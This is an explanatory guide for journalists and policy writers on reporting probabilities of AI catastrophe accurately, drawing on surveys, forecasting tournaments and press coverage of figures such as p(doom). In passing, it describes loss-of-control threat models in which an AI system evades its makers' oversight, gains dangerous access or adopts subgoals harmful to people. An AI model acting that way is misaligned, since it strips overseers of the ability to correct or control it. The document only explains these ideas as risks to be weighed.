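# How to report a small chance of an AI catastrophe without false balance or alarmism

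## Why a small chance of disaster is hard to report

Some people who build, study or forecast artificial intelligence think it could kill a large part of humanity. Their estimates of the probability range from far below 1% to well above 25%. For years, such numbers circulated mainly among specialists. By the autumn of 2026, after AI researchers had publicly warned of extinction, quoting these numbers had become "suddenly mainstream", according to the economist Tim Harford in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). He doubts that quoting them is a good way to start a serious conversation.

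Journalists and policy writers now have to report estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe to readers who cannot judge them. This is harder than reporting a weather forecast or a drug's side effects because nobody has ever observed such a catastrophe, and specialists' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The loss would also be so great that a one in a hundred chance of it may deserve more attention than a small harm that is nearly certain. A writer can misdescribe the spread of expert opinion, leave readers more or less afraid than the evidence warrants, or do both in one headline.

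### What kinds of catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" takes in at least three kinds of event. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research that advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed, describe the mechanisms involved:

- Misuse for mass-casualty weapons: an AI system gives people without the relevant training instructions, laboratory troubleshooting and practical know-how for making a biological or chemical weapon, so that more people become able to attempt one.
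- Loss of control: a capable system whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions evades their oversight and keeps operating, and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all.
- Failure of critical systems: AI agents, which act without waiting for human approval, make an error while running something like an energy or financial network, and the error spreads to other agents before anyone can step in.

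Each mechanism includes a disputed step. Some experts think that a would-be poisoner would still struggle to get equipment and materials, however good the instructions. Evidence of errors cascading between agents in real use is limited. Loss of control is the strangest of these ideas to a newcomer, because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, as saying that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts to help it complete the task someone set. According to Bengio and colleagues, the system would also need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do harm. Experts disagree about all of these.

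The size of the disaster matters as much as its cause. Several forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, or over 800 million people today. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Humanity might recover from an engineered epidemic that killed a billion people, which would be a global catastrophe, while a permanent takeover by AI systems could be existential even if it killed nobody. People in the field often reduce these distinctions to "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. They often state it without a definition or a deadline.

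### Why a small number can matter

A tail risk is an outcome that people judge unlikely but so harmful that it can dominate a decision. People usually weigh one by its expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion). By the same calculation, a 2% chance of extinction comes to more than 160 million expected deaths. A 2% chance can sound like nothing or like an emergency, depending a good deal on whether the reader does this multiplication.

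The result of the multiplication is only as reliable as the probability used in it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. If the 1% is a guess, the case for those measures rests on a guess. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists.

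### Too weak and too strong

False balance means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly split. It often comes from a wish to be fair, but interest groups such as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have also used it to make well-established science look contested. AI risk is a less clear-cut case because there is no settled answer, but a writer can still misrepresent how opinions are distributed. For example, a broadcaster who pairs someone certain of extinction with someone who laughs at the idea leaves out all the views in between.

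Alarmism means presenting a danger as more likely, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Unwarranted reassurance means presenting it as less so.

In an invented survey, 200 AI researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100. The median answer is 2%, half of the answers lie between 0.5% and 8%, and a few are above 50%. One newspaper reports the survey under the headline "Experts disagree about AI danger", and another under "Experts warn AI will kill us".

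The first headline is true but nearly useless, because it would fit almost any scientific dispute. Readers may picture two equal camps, one expecting disaster and the other safety, when most of these researchers think disaster is unlikely but possible. The second headline presents a 2% chance as a certainty, drops the date, and turns the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity into the death of everybody. A fair sentence need not be much longer than either: "The typical researcher put the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about one in fifty, but the answers varied widely and rest on judgement, not data."

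Warnings from people who are worried about AI can have the same faults. The blogger Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, discussed a post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would end normal life for his readers within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wennerberg thought that dry qualifiers had obscured the threat. He granted that the protest group Stop AI was at least clear, with posters saying that AI will kill us all. Neither warning helps an outsider much in judging the risk. The media columnist Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained similarly that press coverage of the debate left the public "uncomfortably short on answers".

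### Two senses of calibration

We can call a report too weak or too strong only if we have a standard to compare it with. A report that matches the standard well is usually called calibrated, but that word has two senses that are easy to confuse.

In the first sense, calibration describes the forecaster. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days for which she announced a 30% chance. Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's method for holding experts to this standard, which is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Waiting doesn't help with forecasts of human extinction, because humanity's survival to the deadline would fit a forecast of 1% and a forecast of 20% almost equally well, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check.

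Perhaps forecasters could be judged by their track record on other questions. Tetlock is part of a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about the larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this kind of inference. They say that someone with a good record of predicting elections would not persuade us that aliens will land within a year.

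They also have a mathematical objection. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other never goes below 1%, so he gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. Their scores will barely differ, because the 1% floor affects only one event in a hundred and changes those forecasts by less than a percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure based on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the average gap is on the order of 0.01 squared, or one ten-thousandth. Luck moves the scores far more than that (their variance is about 0.1). For a 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which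 squares the forecaster's errors, the number is about a trillion.

Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and similar arithmetic gives a total nearer a hundred thousand, of which about a thousand would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Collecting that many would be hard but not unrealistic for small, frequent mishaps. It would be impossible for extinction, which can't be observed repeatedly.

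In the second sense, a reader is well calibrated if what she believes after reading matches the evidence available at the time: roughly what figures the specialists give, how far apart they are, and how little data supports them. Anyone can check this now by giving people the article about the invented survey, asking them what the typical researcher answered, and comparing their replies with 2%. If they say 50%, the article has failed, even if the researchers later turn out to have been far too optimistic. But readers can match a survey perfectly even when the survey is worthless, so they also need to learn how weak the evidence is.

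### Is the probability low at all?

Calling the chance of an AI catastrophe "small" or "low-probability" takes a side, because some people think it is high. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), a sceptic who finds such forecasts hard to credit, notes that the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Gowers remarks that 30% within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. A table in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at above 80% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95%.

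Others would say that "a small chance" overstates the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss-of-control catastrophes implausible because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The AI forecasters that Harford cites put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%.

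People do not agree on which numbers count as low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report this, would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

Some critics reject the numbers altogether. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured or calculated anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion. A forecaster can draw on past cases, as a car insurer does, or on a reliable theory. Astronomers have some of both for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither, so they are left with personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can in principle be given a probability, but they argue that these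 particular probabilities are unfounded and that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of them.

Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable" while adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, but he also said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same BBC interview. When Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's figure of 10–20% rested on neither science nor research, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen, as the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). These statements can be consistent, because a person can have no good way of choosing between 5% and 20% and still think 1% indefensible. But Hinton is then using the number to signal concern,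 and a reporter who presents it as a measurement changes its meaning.

Rejecting the numerical estimates does not show that the risk is low, either. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of possible risk levels. They do not say that the risk is zero or that governments should do nothing, so a reporter who describes them as sceptics who put the chance near zero has misreported them. It is safer to say whose estimate is small, and to treat the refusal to give a number as a separate position.

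The work therefore has a natural order. The writer first establishes what a probability claim means, then looks at what surveys and forecasts have found and how far to trust them. Only then can the writer sensibly decide how much space to give each side. Next, the writer chooses the words and numbers and, in policy writing, presents the size of the loss alongside its probability. The tone, the examples and the other risks to mention come after that. After publication, the writer needs to revise the warning publicly as the evidence changes and test whether readers ended up better informed. The extinction warnings of September 2026 are a good case for trying all these steps, before summarizing what the evidence supports and what it leaves open.

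## Pinning down what a probability claim says

"A 10% chance of AI doom" could describe dozens of different forecasts. Before repeating such a figure, a writer should find out five things:

1. Which event is the probability for?
2. By what date?
3. On what condition, if any?
4. From what cause?
5. Whose probability is it?

The answers are usually in the original interview or survey question, but people tend to leave them out when they repeat the number. Sometimes the forecaster never gave an answer, and the writer should then say so rather than guess.

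### Which event

Some people who talk about "doom" have literal extinction in mind, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Researchers use tighter definitions, but the events they define differ enormously in size:

- Extinction: the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and compares predictions, asked about this in an early tournament. The answer was near 3% for this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.
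- "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species": the research group AI Impacts uses this wording in its large surveys of AI researchers, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains.
- Mass death: the threshold for a global catastrophe, with over a tenth of humanity dead within five years. A panel of experts gave probabilities for it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.
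- A major harm event: at least 50 people die, or the damage reaches $100 billion. The institute asked the same panel of experts about this one.

The median expert on the panel thought a major harm event more likely than not by 2050, but put the chance of mass death caused by AI at only 2%. The threshold for mass death, a tenth of humanity, is about 16 million times as many people as the threshold of 50 for a major harm event. The headline "Experts expect an AI disaster by 2050" would fairly describe the first result but badly misrepresent the second.

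Four invented disasters show where the definitions part ways:

| What AI causes | Extinction | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Over 10% die within five years | 50 deaths or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack costs $200 billion and kills nobody | No | No | No | Yes |
| An epidemic kills a billion people in two years, and humanity recovers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take permanent control and kill nobody | No | Yes | No | Depends on the damage |
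| Everybody dies within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two middle definitions overlap, but each covers outcomes the other doesn't, so a writer can't treat a 5% estimate from AI Impacts and a 2% estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute as competing estimates of the same risk.

The word "catastrophic" is also imprecise. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy.

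### By what date

Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in those n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

To go the other way, from a total probability P to a yearly risk, the formula is p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

If one forecaster gives 10% within ten years and another gives 5% by 2100, the first forecaster's yearly risk is some fifteen times the second's, even though the two figures differ only by a factor of two. A 10% chance in ten years is about 1.05% a year, while 5% over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is about 0.07% a year. Over ten years, the second forecaster's figure is about 0.7%. If the first forecaster's yearly risk lasted until 2100, the total would reach 54%.

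A forecast with no deadline covers all the future, so it must be at least as high as the same person's forecast for any fixed period. AI Impacts makes this point about its own survey, in which only one of three versions of the extinction question had a hundred-year limit.

The conversion helps check whether two figures are roughly comparable, but it assumes a constant rate, which is a poor model for AI. The danger depends on what AI systems can do, how widely people use them and how good the safeguards are, and all of these are changing fast. The risk might also be concentrated in the few years after systems first become capable of taking over. And if we don't know whether the yearly risk is high or low, each safe year is some evidence that it is low.

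The annual risk implied by the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) is far from constant. The forecasts come from AIRO, a project in which AI models do the forecasting. In September 2026 the models' median probability that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. By the formula above, the risk is roughly 0.01% in the first year, 0.14% a year until 2030, 0.29% a year until 2050 and 0.14% a year after that. Spreading the 12.3% evenly over the years to 2100 would overstate the first year's risk by a factor of about eighteen. It is better to give the forecaster's own deadline and to convert to an annual risk only for comparison, with the assumption stated.

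### On what condition

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine a slow world, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a fast world, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2% in the slow world and 10% in the fast one. Anyone who reports the 10% without the condition has assumed that the fast world is certain.

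A forecaster from the group Samotsvety (2024) showed how to combine conditional probabilities into an overall one when estimating whether AI would cause a million deaths. The forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and gave the deaths a 70% chance if it did and a 20% chance if it didn't. The overall probability is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%, so a headline that reported the 70% without its condition would nearly double the forecast.

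Some conditions are easy to miss because they don't sound like conditions. The experts in the MIT study judged a "business as usual" future, in which governments and companies adopt no new measures against AI risks. Their answers describe what might happen without such measures, which people may well adopt.

### From what cause

It can be unclear whether a disaster counts as an AI catastrophe, for example if AI-guided weapons killed a tenth of humanity in a war that two governments had started. The Samotsvety forecaster counted AI-powered wars and noted that this overlapped with the group's separate forecast for war. AIRO's models had to judge whether AI was the "proximate", or immediate, cause. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered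 the dangers that don't involve AI substantial in their own right.

A writer should check whether a figure covers catastrophes from any source, those in which AI plays some part, or only those that AI directly causes. Adding the forecast for AI to the forecast for war may count the same deaths twice. It also helps to know whether the forecaster had misuse or loss of control in mind, since keeping dangerous instructions from a would-be poisoner requires different measures from keeping an AI system under human oversight.

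### Whose probability

"Experts say 5%" might refer to one person's answer, the median (middle) answer of thousands, an average, or the output of a computer program. The median and the average can differ widely. If nine people answer 1% and one answers 91%, the median is 1% and the average is 10%. AIRO's 6% for 2050 is the median of four AI models, whose answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

People also merge claims from different speakers. In September 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna wrote that Anthropic's lead safety researcher had resigned and had given a 10% chance of human extinction, with no deadline (Khanna, 2026). He had combined two people. Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but gave no percentage. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10% "within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill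 all humans* (2026). Care2's petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* then opened with a warning about 2030. A reader who combines the number in the title with the date in the first line gets 10% by 2030, a forecast that neither man made. At a constant rate, that would mean more than twice as much risk per year as 10% over ten years.

### How a 25% chance of things going badly became extinction

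The most widely repeated estimate in this debate may be that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On a podcast in October 2023, he put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Newcomer quoted this accurately, and TheBlaze included his next remark, that there was a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. But NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) opened with a "one-in-four chance of wiping out humanity". It gave only the top of the range and changed a disaster for civilisation into human extinction, even though it quoted Amodei's own words in the next paragraph.

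Two years later, on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The article records no deadline and no definition of "badly".

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced AIRO by stating that Amodei had estimated "a 25% chance of human extinction" within the next few decades. The statement links to the 2025 Axios article, but Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor the next few decades in his answer.

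Amodei's answer implies only that his probability of extinction is at most 25%, and it could be far lower, because extinction is just one way for things to go really badly. The institute's reading has some support, since he was answering a question about p(doom), which Axios itself explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But he objected to the term and chose his own words, and his 2023 wording would cover a collapse that left billions alive. His two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future, so either he was speaking loosely or "badly" covers a wide range of outcomes.

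The error matters more because the institute set Amodei's 25% beside its experts' 2% to show how widely forecasts vary. Forecasts do vary, but an unknown part of this gap exists because Amodei's figure is for an undefined bad outcome with no stated date, while the experts' figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

Other outlets changed what the figure appears to refer to. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* tied it in the headline to job losses and security risks, which makes the claim far too mild. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* kept the original words but put them in a list of extinction estimates, so a hurried reader would probably mistake them for one. A transcript site's summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), says he reaffirmed 10–25% for "civilizational collapse". A writer who uses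 the number should quote his description of the event, give the date of the interview and add that he set no deadline.

### Capability dates and chains of steps

Many AI forecasts estimate when systems will be able to do something, such as outperform the best human researchers. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, distinguishes the date of a capability from the date of a disaster. For a dangerous capability in 2030 to mean extinction in 2030, people would also have to deploy the system, and it would have to defeat the safeguards and kill everyone, all by the same year. He makes a similar point about benchmarks. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. A rising trend is relevant to a forecast, but turning it into a date for a catastrophe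 requires a causal model.

Even when the Forecasting Research Institute's experts assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans by 2030, their median probability of a global catastrophe by that year was 1%.

One way to estimate the chance that an AI capability leads to catastrophe is to list the steps between them, guess a probability for each and multiply. This works only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Davila Montenegro warns that the uncertainties may be linked, and this can change the estimate substantially.

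Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps: an AI system evades oversight, it gains access to dangerous equipment, and people fail to stop it. A forecaster gives each step a 26% probability and multiplies the three to get about 1.8%. But suppose all three steps depend on how careful the developers are, and the developers are equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has a 50% probability if they are careless and 2% if they are careful. Each step still has a 26% probability overall, but the chance of all three is now about 6.3%, roughly three and a half times the first answer, because carelessness makes every step more likely at once.

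An early step can also make later ones less likely, in which case multiplying their separate probabilities gives too high a figure. For example, some of the institute's experts expected that smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections before deaths reached 10% of humanity.

The number of steps also affects the result. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, so a forecaster who is reluctant to call anything nearly certain can make almost any danger look small by dividing it into many steps. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. If the Samotsvety forecaster had counted only the route through superintelligence, the total would have been 28% instead of 40%. When a source presents a probability calculated this way, the writer should ask for the steps, how they depend on one another and which other routes the forecaster left out.

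### A sentence to fill in

The five answers fit into one sentence:

> [Person or group] put the chance that [cause] will lead to [event] by [date] at [figure], assuming [condition].

A writer could report the estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel this way: "The median expert in a 2026 survey gave a 10% chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, assuming that AI overtakes the best humans by 2030."

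A report of Amodei's estimate should say what he left unspecified: "Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going 'really, really badly' with AI, but did not define that outcome or give a date."

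## What expert surveys and forecasts found, and how far to trust them

The best-known survey figure in this debate is 5%. It comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which invited about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. AI Impacts paid them $50 each, and its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people's views on risk wouldn't affect whether they took part.

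Each participant got one of three versions of the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The broadest version had no deadline and covered any advance in AI. A second covered only a failure to control AI systems, and the third covered only the next 100 years. The median answer for each version was either 5% or 10%.

The broadest version of the question had a median of 5%, from 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used an adapted form of the question with an audience at Harvard. The 10% must therefore come from a narrower version. One person who gave both answers would be contradicting themselves, because the broad version includes all the narrower events. But different people answered each version, and people like round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%. A reporter shouldn't read anything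 into the difference.

### Median, mean and "5% of researchers"

A median of 5% means that at least half of the participants answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. The mean answer to the same question was 16.2%. The lower half of the answers can't have averaged more than 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27.4%. "Researchers put the risk at 5%" and "researchers put the risk at 16%" describe the same set of answers. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean reflects the much higher figures that a sizeable minority gave. Writers should say whether the figure they report is the median or the mean.

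Medians have another peculiarity. In a separate question, the survey told participants to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the 2,704 responses:

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |
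| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |

The means add up to 100% but the medians only to 75%, so the median column may not match any one researcher's views. The table also contains good news that reports about extinction tend to leave out. The median probability for an extremely good outcome was twice that for an extremely bad one.

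The median answer was 5%, which means that at least 660 of the 1,321 people who answered the broadest question put the chance at 5% or higher. If a newspaper reported this as "Five per cent of AI researchers believe that AI will wipe out humanity", it would imply that only about 66 of them held that belief. The sentence confuses the size of the probability with the number of people who hold it, and it also changes "might" to "will". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, though otherwise critical of the survey, correctly reported that half of the respondents had given a probability of 5% or more.

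The 2023 figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round with over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and its report was public by October 2026. The latest AI Impacts figure on extinction should come from that report, with the 2023 medians cited only as earlier results.

### Why only 3% named existential risk

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers a different kind of question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint site and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey ran in June and July 2024, but the paper came out in March 2026. The team sorted the 3,718 answers to this question into categories, and 3.4% fell under existential risk.

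This result and the AI Impacts result can both be true, because a researcher can think AI might cause extinction and still worry more about something else. A headline such as "Only 3% of AI researchers think AI threatens humanity" would therefore be misleading. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%. Three of them worry about it more than anything else, and the other 97 worry more about fake news, fraud or unemployment, which they consider nearly certain. For this group, AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and UCL would report that 3% named extinction as their biggest worry.

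No other concern came close to a majority in the UCL survey either. The most common answer, malicious use, got 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Environmental harm got 1.3%, but that doesn't mean nearly 99% of AI researchers think data centres are harmless. The percentages also depend on how answers were categorised. O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted "alignment and control", the worry that AI systems won't follow human interests, at 4.0% and "disempowerment" at 1.0%. Some respondents who gave those answers may have had the same disasters in mind, but the percentages can't simply be added because a single answer could fall into as many as three categories.

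The two results are still odd when taken together. If a researcher sincerely believed in a 5% chance of human extinction and multiplied it by the number of deaths, almost every other worry would look small. Perhaps many of those who write "5%" don't mean it that literally. Or perhaps people worry about what is likely, close and within their power to change, whatever the expected number of deaths. Neither survey shows which explanation is right, so a careful writer would leave both open.

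The share of people who want AI development slowed can't be used as a probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses while thinking extinction absurd. Another might put the chance of extinction at 10% and still oppose a slowdown because a less careful country would take the lead.

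### What forecasters and AI safety leaders said

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, whereas surveys of researchers take each person 15 minutes. The tournament brought together specialists in several dangers and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and paid them for persuading one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

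Those figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, not just AI. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the 29 AI experts and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters. Forecasters within each group disagreed enormously. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The forecasts are also dated, because the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared.

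In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of organisations that work on existential risks. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. One participant put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw most of the danger in disempowerment, which need not mean a bad future. It would be wrong to report that "AI safety leaders see a one in four chance of extinction", because the 25% also includes permanent disempowerment.

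The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, produced the 2% estimate for 2050 that appeared earlier. For a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, the experts' other medians were 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. Their forecasts for the slow and rapid worlds described earlier show how much depends on the speed of progress:

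| Speed of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, describes this as a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the estimated risk by 2030 rose more than twelvefold. The panel was also less divided than one might expect. For the smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%. Superforecasters were therefore slightly more pessimistic here, although they are often cast as the people who think AI is safe.

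The newest forecasts come from four AI models used by AIRO, the Automated AI Risk Outlook. In September 2026 their median for 2030 was close to the experts' figure, but their medians for 2050 and 2100 were two to three times the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute justifies the project by noting that in July an AI model matched superforecasters on its test of forecasting ability. This is a real achievement, but the test can only use questions whose answers arrive soon. The four models' forecasts are also far from independent. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all were probably trained on much of what humans have written about p(doom), perhaps including the surveys described here. Agreement among them would therefore be weak grounds for a headline, and their answers for 2050 differed by a factor of five.

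The six sources side by side:

| Source and date | Who answered | How they came to answer | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts, 88 superforecasters | Recruited for a months-long contest | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | About 15% of those invited | Extinction or similar disempowerment; one version with a 100-year limit | Medians 5% or 10% |
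| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% of those invited began the survey | Their greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Attendees who agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Members of a standing panel | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity | Medians 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
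| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO, September 2026 | Four AI models | Highest scores on an index of capability | AI is the immediate cause of at least 10% of humanity dying | Medians 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake because the rows cover different events and deadlines, and one of the figures isn't a probability.

### Who chose to answer

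The respondents differed at least as much as the questions. The audience at the Harvard event, who had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, gave a mean of 50.5% and a median answer in the 40–60% range. The people at the February summit, most of whom had made a career of the subject, gave 25%. Published AI researchers gave 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection among the likely reasons for its high figures, along with a change to the wording and the two years of AI progress since the AI Impacts survey.

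A summit on existential risk attracts a self-selected group, because someone who thinks the danger is one in a million will probably work on something else. This doesn't show that the attendees are wrong, and they have thought about the question far longer than most people. But we can't infer from their median estimate what AI experts in general believe, so a reporter should describe the group before giving the number.

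The 2022 tournament had a milder form of the problem. About 42% of its experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement guessed that the experts who were willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, that would push the experts' estimates up.

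Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on questions that were settled within about two years, where forecasters usually do well by assuming that little will change. That habit could lead them to underestimate the risk of something unprecedented. Many of the strongest sceptics don't appear in any of these samples because they refuse to give a number.

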